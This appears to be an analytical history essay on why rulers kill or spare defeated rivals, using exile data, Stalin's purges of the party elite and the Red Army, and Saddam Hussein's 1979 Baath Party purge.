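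Only two of the exiles, Juan José Torres of Bolivia and Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua, were assassinated abroad. Kubota and colleagues conclude that exile does not generally work as a punishment, and that researchers should stop counting it together with prison and death. In the terms of the Killing Game, exile is closer to being spared than to being killed. This changes the meaning of the headline figures, because half of the punished leaders in Goemans's data had gone into exile, many of them probably because they had found a safe way out.

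Exiling a rival can also endanger the winner. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch (2023) use comparisons across countries in *I'll Be Back?* to argue that exiled rulers destabilise the countries they leave. Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end or a launching pad for opposition?*, a summary of research on exile, reports that an exiled former leader makes civil conflict, coups and mass protest at home more likely. This may be partly because countries that drive their leaders abroad were already unstable. But *Returning home to politics* (2026) notes that many deposed leaders go back into politics after they return, so it is plausible that a spared loser will try again.

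### Does the fear of a bad end lead rulers to kill?

A ruler who expects prison or death if he loses power has a motive to destroy his rivals first. The figures on leaders' fates make this motive plausible, but they do not show that rulers act on it, because they cover what happened to rulers who lost power but not how those rulers had treated the rivals they defeated.

The Killing Game does not predict that more frightened rulers will kill more, either. Greater fear of execution makes sparing a rival possible in more situations, because a ruler who has never killed a rival has more to lose by starting. In a country where every winner kills, the same fear only gives him another reason to kill a rival who might kill him. Fear can therefore lead a ruler to spare a rival or to kill him, depending on whether he thinks sparing him would make his own execution less likely. Even an accurate measure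 of each ruler's fear would not be enough to predict what he did.

Researchers have mostly studied how this fear affects foreign policy. Goemans finds that leaders who start an international crisis or war face a lower risk of irregular removal, and suggests that a ruler who fears a coup may start a conflict for that reason. His 2010 work with Debs also uses leaders' expected fates to explain war. One of Goemans's examples, however, is also about a ruler destroying his rivals.

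In 1978 Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, began purging his inner circle, most prominently his vice-president and army commander, General Idris Mustafa Adrisi. After Adrisi had a highly suspicious car accident, two regiments revolted. Amin crushed the revolt and sent troops into Tanzania after the survivors, which started a war. Tanzanian soldiers later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an area where no Tanzanian troops had yet been. Their commanders concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and dumped the bodies there to look like battle casualties. Amin lost the war and his office in 1979 and lived in exile until his death in 2003. In this case a threatened ruler killed suspected enemies, but he had a mutiny to put down regardless of what he expected to happen to him after losing power.

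Changes in international justice offer something closer to a test, because they altered what some rulers could expect without first changing their rivals at home. In 1998 British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London, and governments adopted the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court. After that, exile was less safe for leaders who had presided over atrocities. Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, finds that such leaders once went into exile at almost the same rate as others, but have become about six times less likely to flee abroad. Exile overall has become rarer since the late 1990s, and Kubota and colleagues credit Krcmaric with tracing the decline to this change in international justice.

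The effect on violence went in both directions. Krcmaric (2015), in *The Justice Dilemma*, finds that civil conflicts since 1998 have lasted longer when the leader in power had a record of atrocities, a pattern that did not exist before. He also finds that leaders became about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities, and argues that they wanted to keep exile open in case they needed it. This resembles the reasoning in the sparing equilibrium, since a leader tries to keep a clean record but has less reason to hold back once he has spoiled it.

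Much else changed in world politics around the same time, so the new courts may not account for all of the fall in atrocities. Kubota and colleagues found no sign that leaders who went into exile after the late 1990s had better or worse human rights records than earlier exiles. If abusive rulers had stopped fleeing, later exiles should have had better records. But their measure covers all kinds of state abuse, not just mass atrocities, so the two findings may not conflict.

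More importantly for the Killing Game, a mass atrocity is different from the execution of a defeated rival. A leader might decide against massacring civilians for fear of a foreign court but still have a captured general shot. The people who would want revenge for the general are in the leader's own country, and they may take power next.

A direct test would record how each ruler treated the rivals he defeated and what happened to him when he lost power. It would also have to include rulers who killed their rivals and died in office, since leaving them out would make killing look more dangerous than it was. Goemans's analysis covers wars, economic growth, institutions and how leaders came to power, but has no variable for the treatment of defeated rivals.

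## Party archives: Stalin and the old Bolsheviks

The old Bolsheviks were people who had joined Lenin's party before it took power in 1917, and several had once been Joseph Stalin's equals or superiors. In the 1920s he defeated first Leon Trotsky, then Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, and by 1929 the "Rightists" Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky. Trotsky went into exile abroad, and the others recanted and took lesser posts. Between 1936 and 1938 Stalin had most of the defeated leaders shot, along with most of the party's Central Committee, whose members had largely supported him. Since the early 1990s historians have been able to trace these killings in Soviet party and police archives.

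### From the Kirov murder to the first trial

On 1 December 1934, Leonid Nikolaev shot and killed Sergei Kirov, the party chief in Leningrad. Stalin left for Leningrad that night and interrogated Nikolaev the next day. Two days after the murder, the Politburo approved an emergency law for terrorism cases that limited investigations to ten days and let courts pass sentence without witnesses or appeal.

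Stalin then ordered the political police, the NKVD, to blame Zinoviev and Kamenev for Kirov's murder, although he had no evidence against them. According to *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (Jansen and Petrov, 2002), the NKVD's leaders distrusted this story and tried to disregard the order. Stalin had Nikolai Yezhov, a rising party official, supervise the investigation, and threatened the NKVD's chief, Genrikh Yagoda, with a punch in the face. In January 1935 Zinoviev, Kamenev and their associates received sentences of five to ten years for "ideological involvement" in the murder.

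That June the Central Committee expelled Avel Yenukidze, who ran the Kremlin staff, from the party. Yezhov accused him of hiring and protecting plotters, but did not accuse him of plotting. From then on, a loyal Communist could be in danger for having been lenient towards Stalin's old opponents.

In the summer of 1936 Yagoda proposed trying Trotsky's followers alone, but Stalin insisted on trying them together with Zinoviev's. The NKVD had information that the two groups had formed a bloc in 1932, and Stalin and Yezhov inflated this into a terrorist conspiracy. In August a Moscow court condemned Zinoviev, Kamenev and fourteen others to death, and executioners shot them immediately. When the prosecutor announced during the trial that he would investigate the Rightists too, Tomsky killed himself.

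Georgy Pyatakov, a former Trotskyist, had been due to serve as a prosecutor at the trial. When he fell under suspicion, he offered to shoot the condemned personally, including his former wife. Yezhov called the offer absurd, and a month later the police arrested Pyatakov.

### The purge reaches Stalin's supporters

On 25 September 1936 Stalin telegraphed the Politburo from his holiday resort that Yagoda was incapable of exposing the conspirators and that the police were four years behind. Yezhov replaced him as head of the NKVD, and Yagoda became minister of communications. Yagoda hurried south to clear up what he took for a misunderstanding, but the head of Stalin's bodyguard, until then his own subordinate, would not let him in. Six months later, when Yagoda had long since lost control of the police, they arrested him. Stalin told the Central Committee that it would have been dangerous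 to leave him free for even one more day.

The second Moscow trial, in January 1937, convicted Pyatakov, Karl Radek and other former oppositionists. Bukharin and Rykov were still free. The previous December, Stalin had admitted to the Central Committee that nothing directly tied them to a terrorist group. At the committee's next meeting, in February and March 1937, Yezhov demanded their execution. Some members thought this too severe, so Stalin proposed referring the case to the NKVD, whose officers arrested both men on the spot.

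Stalin also told the meeting that careless party leaders had helped foreign agents into important posts. Over the following months the police arrested many Central Committee members who had never belonged to any opposition. In June 1937 the committee expelled 31 of its full and non-voting candidate members at a single meeting. Counting earlier expulsions and two suicides, it had now lost 47 of the 139 people elected to it in 1934.

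Days later Stalin extended the terror to the general population. On 2 July the Politburo told regional officials to work out how many former kulaks and criminals to shoot or imprison. The resulting order, No. 00447, set a first target of 75,950 executions, which the leadership repeatedly raised. Separate "national operations" targeted Poles, Germans and others whom Stalin suspected of links with hostile states. The party also continued to purge its own members. It expelled about 20,500 in the first half of 1937 and 97,000 in the second, when expulsion often led to arrest.

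Bukharin, Rykov and Yagoda stood trial together at the third Moscow trial in March 1938. Prosecutors accused Yagoda, among other things, of trying to poison Yezhov by having mercury sprayed in his office. Soviet investigators confirmed in the 1980s that Yezhov had staged the poisoning. One of his officers had rubbed mercury into the furnishings, and the police had beaten an NKVD employee until he confessed. Jansen and Petrov recount a colleague's later testimony that Yezhov attended the executions and had Yagoda beaten first.

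Stalin gave Yezhov a new deputy, Lavrenty Beria, whom Stalin's own successors would execute in 1953. The leadership ended the mass operations in November 1938, and by December Beria had replaced Yezhov. In January 1939 a commission that included Beria accused Yezhov of letting his men beat false confessions out of innocent people. Yezhov was tried in February 1940 and executed within days.

### The lists and the losses

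The three trials had only a few dozen defendants. Many more members of the elite died through a procedure that *“The Lists” of Extrajudicial Convictions in the Period 1937–1938* (Rachinsky, 2019) reconstructs from the surviving papers. NKVD officials compiled lists of prisoners and assigned each one to the first category, death, or the second, ten years in a camp. Stalin usually signed first and a few colleagues signed after him, sometimes crossing out a name or writing "wait" beside it. A military court then heard each case for five or ten minutes and passed the sentence already chosen. Another 540 prisoners, all former NKVD employees, were executed without a hearing.

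The archives hold 383 of these lists, with 43,634 names. Stalin's approval survives on 357 and the signature of Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, on 372. Stanislav Kosior, a Politburo member, signed five, and Stalin later had him shot. The lists included many ordinary citizens as well as senior officials. Jansen and Petrov count 38,679 death sentences that Stalin and his colleagues approved in this way, 3,167 of them on one day in September 1938. Not all of these people died, because the leadership halted the court's work that November before it had reached everyone on the last lists. Some later received lighter sentences, and a few went free.

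Khrushchev (1956) was the first Soviet leader to describe the scale of the party's losses, in a speech to a closed session of a party congress. Of the 139 members and candidates elected to the Central Committee at the 1934 congress, 98 had been arrested and shot. Of the 1,966 delegates to that congress, 1,108 had been arrested, though the number who died can't be determined from that figure. Khrushchev pointed out that 80 per cent of the delegates had joined the party before 1921, when membership could still be dangerous. He thought it inconceivable that such people would have chosen a committee made up mostly of traitors.

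Khrushchev had reasons to blame Stalin. In July 1937, as party leader in Moscow, he had himself reported 8,500 people in the province as candidates for execution. According to the Muzeum Pamięci Sybiru, a Polish museum, four men who had signed the lists, including Molotov, were sitting behind him as he spoke. But he told the congress that there were 383 lists, the same number historians later found.

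Soviet police statistics record 681,692 death sentences in 1937 and 1938. These statistics are incomplete, and *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (Khlevniuk 2015) cites an estimate of 740,000 from October 1936 to November 1938. The party elite was a small part of either total. Order No. 00447 and the national operations accounted for about 634,000 death sentences. Party members made up less than a tenth of the people arrested, not counting those the party had expelled before 1937. A theory of how rulers treat their rivals therefore has to explain the deaths of the 98 Central Committee members, but it cannot account for most of the Great Terror.

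### What threat was left?

Most of the old oppositionists had no obvious way to threaten Stalin. The first lists were mostly well-known opponents who had spent years in prison or exile, or had only recently come out. Zinoviev and Kamenev had been prisoners for more than a year and a half when the court condemned them. In the coalition example, they would have had too little power for anyone to need to eliminate them.

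The defeated old Bolsheviks might still have mattered in a crisis, because a politician with a famous name could have been useful to discontented officials who had power but no leader. In a 1935 manuscript that Stalin edited, Yezhov wrote that Zinoviev's group was counting on a foreign attack to help it overthrow the leadership. Decades later Molotov defended the terror by saying that enemies of various kinds might have united when war came.

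Stalin could also use the oppositionists to reach other people. Many senior officials had once been their colleagues or friends, so one confession could incriminate many others. When the police arrested Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky in 1937, at the start of the officer purge, Stalin told Yezhov that Tukhachevsky could not have acted alone and must be made to reveal his contacts. This resembles an informed purge, but interrogators obtained names by torture and sometimes chose the names in advance, so it could reach people against whom there had been no information.

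The serving officials whom Stalin purged fit the theory better, because they did have power. A regional first secretary ran a province and filled its offices with his own clients. Of the 58 such secretaries Khlevniuk counted in 1937, Stalin had removed 24 before July and removed 11 more that month. Almost all were gone by the end of the year, and most were later shot. Jansen and Petrov argue that Stalin wanted to replace such men, who had passively resisted earlier campaigns, with younger officials who would carry out any order. That would explain why he removed them, but not why he killed so many instead of giving them harmless jobs.

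### The historians' dispute

Robert Conquest, whose 1968 book made the name "Great Terror" famous, saw the killings as Stalin's deliberate destruction of anyone who might oppose him. *Whitewashing the Great Terror*, in the Quarterly Review, defends Conquest and traces the killings to Stalin's paranoia. Khlevniuk also holds that Stalin directed the terror throughout, and dates the campaign against former oppositionists and senior officials to the second half of 1936.

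It is less clear whether Stalin had a detailed plan. In September 1936 Yezhov drafted a letter to him arguing against another public trial and proposing only expulsion from the Central Committee and exile as the minimum punishment for the Rightists. Yezhov never sent it, but he evidently did not know that Stalin wanted more trials, if Stalin had yet decided on them. That same month the prosecutor announced that there was not enough evidence against Bukharin and Rykov. Jansen and Petrov think this was meant to put the two men off their guard, which is plausible, but Stalin may instead have been undecided. The economic historian Harrison points out that critics of the "strong Stalin" view often attack the idea that Stalin planned years in advance to kill millions, but he could have been in full control without such a plan.

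Khlevniuk gives much weight to Stalin's fear of a "fifth column", people inside the country who would help an invader. The expression came from the Spanish Civil War, which began in July 1936. That November Germany and Japan signed a pact against the Communist International, and in July 1937 Japan attacked China. In June 1937 Stalin told his military council that the arrested commanders had wanted to make "a second Spain" of the Soviet Union. Bukharin, writing to Stalin from prison, linked the purge to both the approach of war and the new constitution. These documents make the fear credible, but it explains the national operations better than the party purge, because a country at war needs experienced officials and intelligence officers. Molotov's answer was that Stalin would rather lose some innocent people than risk wavering once the war had begun.

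James Harris's *The Great Fear* uses intelligence materials from Russian archives to trace how Soviet leaders' exaggerated fear of plots and invasion led them to attack enemies largely of their own making, according to a summary by CRASSH (2017), a Cambridge research centre. This is an extreme case of the dictator's dilemma, with a ruler acting on reports that his own demands have corrupted. The history of the NKVD partly supports this account. Georgy Molchanov, who headed the department responsible for political cases, did not believe in an active Trotskyist underground and obstructed the search for one. The police arrested him in early 1937 and shot him that October, which gave his colleagues a strong reason to find conspiracies.

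But Stalin had a large part in creating those reports. He ordered the false case against Zinoviev over police objections, rewrote the description of the conspiracy and read the interrogation records. He may have come to believe a story he had ordered others to invent, or he may have believed from the start that his enemies were guilty and the police only had to find proof. His remark that Tukhachevsky could not have acted alone sounds like genuine suspicion, but he made it in a discussion about using torture.

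J. Arch Getty puts more weight on conflict between Moscow and the regional party bosses. According to Khlevniuk, who disagrees with him, Getty argues that Stalin wanted to use contested elections under the 1936 constitution against the regional secretaries, and that the secretaries, afraid of losing, pressed him to drop the contests and approve mass killing. Some of the record supports Getty. Regional leaders warned in June 1937 that enemies were preparing for the elections, and in October the leadership abandoned contested candidacies.

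Getty's main evidence is a Politburo decision of 28 June 1937 to allow executions in Western Siberia, whose party leader, Robert Eikhe, had asked for it. Khlevniuk replies that Yezhov's deputy had told the Siberian police to build the case weeks earlier, and that Yezhov passed their fabricated material to Stalin. He has found no evidence that Stalin intended real elections or that the secretaries could force anything on him. Stalin had nearly all of the secretaries shot within months, and later had Eikhe killed too. This strongly supports Khlevniuk, since men powerful enough to dictate terms to Stalin would hardly have let him do it. Local officials had some freedom, particularly to choose whom to arrest and to ask for higher quotas, but Moscow set the quotas and decided when to stop.

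The lists show especially clearly that Stalin was in command. In August 1938 a visiting court in Stalingrad sentenced prisoners whose list he had not yet approved. The executioners waited a month, until he and two colleagues had signed it and a telegram had arrived from Moscow. Such evidence has largely settled who ordered the killing of the party elite.

Stalin's signature on the lists does not establish why he approved them, partly because the proposed motives overlap. Lazar Kaganovich, who signed 188 of the lists, conceded in old age that the Trotskyists and Rightists might not have been spies, but insisted that they had been ready to make a deal "against the people". If Stalin thought the same way, he knew that the charges were false but still believed that the men were dangerous. He could also have signed because he believed every word of the confessions, or only because he wanted his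 old rivals dead.

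## Personnel records: who was shot in the Red Army

On 11 June 1937 a closed military court tried Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who had been deputy head of the Red Army until a month earlier, and seven other senior officers. Prosecutors accused them of leading a "military-fascist plot" in league with Germany. The court convicted all eight, and they were shot by the end of the next day. By the end of 1938 the police had arrested more than half of the army's generals.

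Stalin's motives are easier to study in the army purge than in the party purge because the personnel records also cover the officers he left alone. If he was following evidence of a plot, most victims should have connections to the alleged plotters. If he was removing anyone who could carry out a coup, the victims should be the ablest and most powerful officers, regardless of their associates.

### The case against Tukhachevsky

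Whitewood (2015), in *Subversion in the Red Army and the Military Purge of 1937-38*, traces how the police built their case in about six weeks. In late April three arrested NKVD officers testified that Tukhachevsky and other commanders had planned a palace coup with Genrikh Yagoda, the fallen police chief. One of the three had headed the department that watched the army for traitors. In early May an arrested brigade commander named Tukhachevsky again. The Politburo demoted him to a provincial command on 10 May, the police arrested him on 22 May, and by 29 May he had confessed under torture. Yan Gamarnik, the army's chief political officer, killed himself on 31 May.

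Rumours from abroad had already cast suspicion on the high command. In January *Pravda*'s Berlin correspondent reported that it had a secret link with the Nazis. In March, according to the NKVD, the French war minister told the Soviet ambassador about a possible German-backed coup. Whitewood (2015), in *The Purge of the Red Army and the Soviet Mass Operations, 1937–38*, points out that Germany may have planted such stories. The Soviet police had also damaged Tukhachevsky's reputation in the 1920s by spreading stories of his disloyalty to trap exiled opponents of the regime. Whitewood concludes that the plot had almost no basis in reality.

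### The fate of 1,844 generals

The Red Army restored personal ranks in 1935 and gave 1,864 men a rank equivalent to general, from brigade commander up to marshal. Zakharov and Sonin (2025), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, compiled data on the 1,844 who were still alive when the mass arrests began. They used published biographies, military archives and questionnaires that party members filled in during 1935 and 1936. For visits to Germany, they used only documents from before 1937, because historians are more likely to have discovered a visit if the officer was later a victim.

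The state executed at least 780 of these men, or 42 per cent. It sent up to 161 to labour camps, where at least 68 died. Another 30 died in custody before trial or killed themselves during arrest. Zakharov and Sonin count these 971 men as victims, but not the 117 others whom the police arrested and later released, at least 95 of whom returned to service. In a later conference abstract, Sonin (2025) puts the executions at over half of the generals, which is higher than the paper's count.

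| Rank | Officers | Victims | Not victims | Fate unknown | Victims as share of known fates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade commander | 1,236 | 566 | 560 | 110 | 50% |
| Division commander | 455 | 274 | 166 | 15 | 62% |
| Corps commander | 113 | 97 | 15 | 1 | 87% |
| Army commander (two grades) | 35 | 31 | 3 | 1 | 91% |
| Marshal | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% |

Of the officers above division commander whose fates are known, 87 per cent were victims. The two marshals who survived were Kliment Voroshilov, the defence minister, and Semyon Budyonny, both old associates of Stalin. The rate was lower among brigade commanders, and would be between 46 and 55 per cent even if all 110 whose fates are unknown had survived or all had been victims, so the missing information makes little difference to the pattern. The pattern was similar further down the ranks in the Pacific Fleet, as the police arrested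 29 of its 34 most senior officers but only 99 of its 879 captain-lieutenants.

Stalin's fear of a coup could explain why senior officers were more likely to be shot, since a corps commander has more troops than a brigade commander. But senior officers were also better known to the prisoners whom interrogators were forcing to name accomplices, which could explain the same pattern.

### What a hunt for plotters should look like

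Zakharov and Sonin use a small network model to distinguish an informed purge from a preventive one. Each of twelve generals is linked to four others. Any one of them may lead a coup, and each link has the same chance of drawing another general in. The coup succeeds if the leader's group grows large enough. The ruler can purge four generals before the coup begins.

They argue that a ruler with no information about who is plotting should spread the purge evenly. With twelve generals arranged in a circle, he would remove every third one. No victim is then linked to another victim, and each survivor is linked to two victims on average. (The paper gives an average of one, but the four victims have sixteen links to the eight survivors.) They argue that a ruler who has identified one plotter should instead remove him and people close to him, so that each victim is linked to at least one other.

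However, an even purge is not always the best way to prevent a coup. Suppose the twelve men stand in a circle and each has links to the nearest two men on each side. Removing every third man leaves the other eight connected, so a coup that needs five men is still possible. Removing two neighbours from one side of the circle and two from the opposite side leaves two separate groups of four, which makes that coup impossible. A preventive purge can therefore also produce some clustering, so clustered arrests in the Red Army would have been hard to explain. A lack of clustering is more informative because it counts against a purge that followed one plotter's contacts.

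### Arrests and command ties

Zakharov and Sonin had complete service records for 1,404 of the officers and identified 6,749 pairs of an officer and his immediate superior. The fates of the two men in a pair were almost unrelated, with a correlation never above 0.06 (1 would be a perfect match). Officers who had served under Tukhachevsky or his co-defendants had a risk about 5 percentage points higher than comparable officers. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with one as large as 11 points. These officers were slightly more likely to be arrested in the spring of 1937, while the police were building the case, but not afterwards.

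Personal ties still had some influence. After the police arrested any of an officer's present or former commanders, his own risk of arrest on a given day was about 28 per cent higher. The arrest of a subordinate made no difference. Ties could also protect officers. Veterans of the First Cavalry Army, the civil war force from which Voroshilov and Budyonny came, had a risk about 12 points lower than that of comparable officers.

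Service records may not fully show how personal ties affected who was shot. Half of all postings lasted less than eleven months, so by 1937 most generals had worked with many others, and almost everyone must have had some tie to a victim. Officers also had friends they had never commanded or served under, and a man under torture could name a friend as easily as a superior. Still, if the purge had mainly been a search for Tukhachevsky's accomplices, his former subordinates should have suffered much more than other officers.

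### Which officers were in most danger

Zakharov and Sonin used regression to separate the effects of rank, age and background. This statistical method estimates how much one characteristic changes the risk when the others stay the same. These results come from their fullest regression, which covers 1,211 officers.

| Characteristic | Change in risk, percentage points | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
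| Ten years older | −14 | Yes |
| Division commander, compared with brigade commander | +9 | Yes |
| Corps commander or higher, compared with brigade commander | +27 | Yes |
| Latvian, compared with Russian | +36 | Yes |
| Belarusian, compared with Russian | +19 | Yes |
| Jewish or Ukrainian, compared with Russian | +15 | Yes |
| Had visited Germany officially | +14 | Yes |
| Major or higher in the imperial army, compared with no service | +12 | No |
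| Professional military education by 1923 | +8 | No |
| Order of the Red Banner by 1926 | −4 | No |
| Joined the party before 1917 | 0 | No |

Latvians had been prominent in the Red Army since the revolution and made up about 5 per cent of its generals. Zakharov and Sonin estimate that nearly 90 per cent of them became victims, compared with 53 per cent of Russians. The Latvians' risk was no higher than the Russians' until the last quarter of 1937, when the NKVD began a nationwide operation against Latvians. Those arrested included Yakov Alksnis, the head of the air force, who had sent Voroshilov proposals for catching spies that April. The timing suggests that the police arrested Latvian officers because of the nationwide policy, not because they had uncovered a group of Latvian plotters in the army.

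The higher risk for officers who had visited Germany is harder to interpret. Before Hitler came to power, the two armies cooperated closely, and the Soviet government sent officers to German courses and manoeuvres. Ieronim Uborevich, who was tried with Tukhachevsky, spent thirteen months in Germany, and in 1928 he called the Germans the "only breathing hole" through which the Red Army could study modern warfare. By 1937 such a visit could support a charge of spying, but it also meant the officer had some of the best training available.

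### Were the victims abler?

Zakharov and Sonin conclude that Stalin specifically targeted the most competent officers, and their main evidence is age. If an army promotes people for both ability and length of service, the younger of two officers with the same rank has risen faster and is probably abler. They put the risk at 66 per cent for a 40-year-old and 38 per cent for a 60-year-old with otherwise average characteristics. But few generals were near 60. Their average age was 43, and a more typical age gap of six years changes the risk by about 8 percentage points.

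More direct signs of ability provide weaker support. Zakharov and Sonin expected holders of the Order of the Red Banner, the country's only military decoration until 1930, to be in greater danger, but they were not. The effect of early military education may be due to chance. In a version of the regression with more officers, senior imperial officers had a risk 14 points higher, a result just short of statistical significance. The Bolsheviks also had a reason unrelated to ability to target these officers, having distrusted them from the start. A 1931 purge aimed at former imperial officers had already led to some 3,000 arrests.

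Youth may indicate ambition or a willingness to take risks rather than ability. Zakharov and Sonin also offer this explanation, citing research that links youth to rebellion. Under either explanation, a young general is dangerous because of what he might do, even if there is no evidence that he is disloyal. The finding therefore supports a preventive purge more strongly than the claim that Stalin was looking for competence.

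The police may also have chosen people against whom they could easily invent a case. Zakharov and Sonin suggest this as a reason so many non-Russians died, since interrogators could accuse them of belonging to a nationalist group. This explains the effect of age less well. Interrogators could search an older man's longer past for a suspicious friend or an old political quarrel, so he should have been in more danger if the police were choosing the easiest cases.

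Younger generals were also more successful in the war that followed. Of 1,107 men who held a general's rank when Germany invaded in June 1941, 35 per cent rose in rank before the war ended. The chance of promotion fell by 1.8 percentage points with each additional year of age, so a general six years younger than a colleague was about 11 points more likely to be promoted. Younger generals also received more of the decorations for leadership in battle, while older ones received more Orders of Lenin. The younger generals were abler on average if the wartime army promoted its best commanders, but armies also promote younger men because they have more stamina and more years left to serve. Most of the 1,107 had not held high rank in 1935, so many probably owed their positions to the purge.

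Harris School of Public Policy (2025) quotes Sonin as saying that Stalin largely targeted "promising young officers". This is true only if "young" means young for their rank, because the most senior commanders were in far more danger than brigade commanders. Together, the characteristics in the regression account for less than a fifth of the variation in who became a victim. Much of the rest may have depended on a name in a confession, an informer's report or a local policeman's choice.

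### Did Stalin believe in the plot?

Whitewood argues that Stalin purged the army late and reluctantly, because he had come to believe that foreign spies had infiltrated it. Whitewood rejects the view that Stalin acted because the army was powerful enough to challenge him. He thinks no ruler would destroy his most experienced officers with a war approaching unless he believed that leaving them in place was more dangerous.

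Stalin had shown restraint before. In 1930 the police were already investigating a supposed military plot, but he did not approve Tukhachevsky's arrest. In early 1937 Voroshilov assured the Central Committee that there were few enemies in the army. Vyacheslav Molotov demanded a thorough check, but no mass purge followed immediately. On 10 May Voroshilov sent Stalin a report claiming that spies and saboteurs had done considerable damage. The Politburo demoted Tukhachevsky the same day, but the police did not arrest him for another twelve days.

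Stalin may have already decided to destroy Tukhachevsky despite the delay, since a ruler would have good reason to separate a popular general from his friends and troops first. He had recently isolated Yagoda in the same way. He may also have wanted to remove Tukhachevsky in 1930 but held back because he thought it too risky.

Zakharov and Sonin's results count against one form of Whitewood's argument. If Stalin had believed in a conspiracy centred on Tukhachevsky and had hunted its members, the officers shot should have had closer career ties to Tukhachevsky than they did. But the results fit a belief that spies had infiltrated the army widely. Voroshilov's report called for checks on every officer, with special attention to political pasts and access to secret documents. Such a search would produce arrests throughout the army, especially among people with foreign contacts or suspect nationalities.

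Stalin could therefore have believed in the spies and still carried out a preventive purge, because he had no reliable information about which officers were guilty. If he sincerely feared infiltration, a powerful general would also have frightened him more than a harmless one. The statistics cannot show whether he acted out of this fear or was cynically attacking potential rivals. The 2025 draft says that its findings "confirm" that Stalin was not reacting to an imminent conspiracy, while Sonin's later abstract says only "we believe".

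### The defeats of 1941

Germany inflicted enormous losses on the Red Army in the first months of the invasion, and many historians have blamed the purge. Zakharov and Sonin call their findings on age the first systematic evidence that the Terror directly contributed to the disaster. But they measured promotions and awards over the whole war, not how armies performed in 1941, and they did not compare units that had lost many commanders to the purge with units that had lost few.

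The purge of the whole officer corps was smaller than people once thought. According to figures from the historian Richard Overy, reproduced in The Concord Review (2021), 34,000 officers were sacked in 1937 and 1938. The NKVD arrested 9,500 of them, and by May 1940 the army had reinstated 11,596 of those dismissed. Earlier estimates were as high as 50,000 victims out of 100,000 officers. HistoryNet puts the victims at no more than 12.5 per cent of officers and suggests that the army's defenders exaggerated the share, partly to shift the blame for the defeats of 1941 onto Stalin.

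These totals understate the damage at the top, where the army lost nearly nine in ten corps commanders. It could replace a lieutenant within months, but learning to command tens of thousands of men takes years. The survivors also had reason to avoid making decisions, because the NKVD could treat any accident or mistake as sabotage. A study of the Transcaucasian military district, which Zakharov and Sonin cite, links the purge there to poorer discipline, more accidents and officers less willing to lead.

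The army's rapid growth also contributed to the inexperience of its junior officers. It commissioned about 57,000 new officers in 1938 alone, more than it had dismissed in the previous two years. Even without a purge, many units would have had inexperienced leaders in 1941. Stalin also ignored repeated warnings of the invasion and left his forces badly prepared for it, and they faced an enemy that had been winning campaigns for almost two years. The purge probably made the defeats worse, especially by removing senior commanders, but the evidence does not show that the Red Army would have avoided them if Tukhachevsky and his colleagues had lived.

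## Film and captured files: Saddam Hussein's purge of 1979

Saddam Hussein purged his colleagues on camera, whereas the execution lists that Stalin's colleagues signed stayed secret for decades. On 22 July 1979, eleven days after Iraq's president told the ruling council that he was resigning, Saddam called the leaders of the Baath Party to a hall in Baghdad. A prisoner named dozens of those present as plotters, and guards took them away. The film survives, and American forces captured several thousand hours of other recordings when they overthrew Saddam in 2003, along with files that historians have used to study how he kept control after the purge.

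### The succession

Ahmad Hassan al-Bakr had been president since the Baath Party took power in 1968. He had heart trouble from 1973, and Saddam, his deputy, gradually became the real ruler. On 11 July 1979 al-Bakr told the Revolutionary Command Council (RCC), the small body that formally governed Iraq, that he was handing the presidency to Saddam. Accounts differ on whether he stepped down willingly.

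Saddam gave his own version in 2004 to George Piro, an FBI agent who questioned him in prison. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) published the FBI's records of these interviews, and Gulf News' *Saddam said he acceded to party's call* reprints the one about the succession. According to Saddam, al-Bakr implored him to take over and threatened to announce it on the radio if he refused. Saddam admitted that some RCC members had asked al-Bakr to stay, offered to take on some of his duties or suggested a delay, but he denied that anyone had opposed him as successor. Piro replied that, according to some former members, the RCC's secretary, Muhyi Abdul-Hussein Mashhadi, had spoken against both the resignation and the choice of Saddam.

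Police arrested Mashhadi on about 15 July, just before Saddam formally took office.

### The meeting and the executions

The Conversation's *Saddam Hussein* recounts that Mashhadi appeared before the party leaders a week later with marks of torture on him. He confessed to belonging to a group that Syria had financed since 1975 and named his supposed accomplices. Guards led them out one at a time. Those still in their seats began shouting their loyalty to Saddam, who sat nearby smoking a cigar. The film shows Saddam weeping at the name of Ghanim Abdul-Jalil, who ran his office and saw him every day. Saddam later told Piro that Abdul-Jalil had not been a friend.

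Three RCC members investigated the case and seven others judged it, sentencing 22 people to death and 33 to prison, and releasing 13. Firing squads shot 21 of the condemned, including Mashhadi, Abdul-Jalil and the deputy prime minister, Adnan Hussein al-Hamdani. The authorities said they could not find the twenty-second.

Accounts give different totals, partly because they count different things. Piro counted about 66 names on the film, while The Conversation gives 50. The court dealt with 68 people, but these included Mashhadi, who was already a prisoner, and the man the police never found, so the total should not match the number led from the hall. Newspapers at the time had far less information. The Press' *Arrests indicate big struggle for power in Iraq* (1979), a Reuters report, noted that Arab newspapers had put the number of arrests at anywhere from 5 to 250. The lowest figure probably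 came from the government's only statement, which mentioned just the five RCC members among the accused.

Sources also disagree on the date of the executions. Executed Today's *1979*, a blog post, says the condemned men were shot on the day of the meeting. But Iraqi officials were still saying at the start of August that nobody had been executed, and Gulf News reported the deaths on 9 August, after the tribunal had announced its sentences. The blog post also describes a wider purge of party members, union leaders and businessmen that condemned several hundred more people, though it says nobody will ever know the exact number.

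Both The Conversation and Executed Today report that Saddam made surviving party members serve on the firing squads. This is the best-known detail of the purge, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the rest. Gulf News mentioned only a firing squad in its report at the time, and the record of Piro's interview includes no question about who did the shooting. If the story is true, the survivors carried out the shootings more than two weeks after the meeting in the hall.

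### Was there a plot?

Rival branches of the Baath Party ruled Iraq and Syria, and in 1978 the two governments began negotiating a union. Saddam publicly supported it. He wanted Michel Aflaq, a founder of the party whom the Syrian branch had marked for death, to lead a reunited party. Hafez al-Assad, Syria's president, reportedly objected to this and to a joint military command. The talks gave some Iraqi officials legitimate dealings with Syria, which a prosecutor could later describe as treason.

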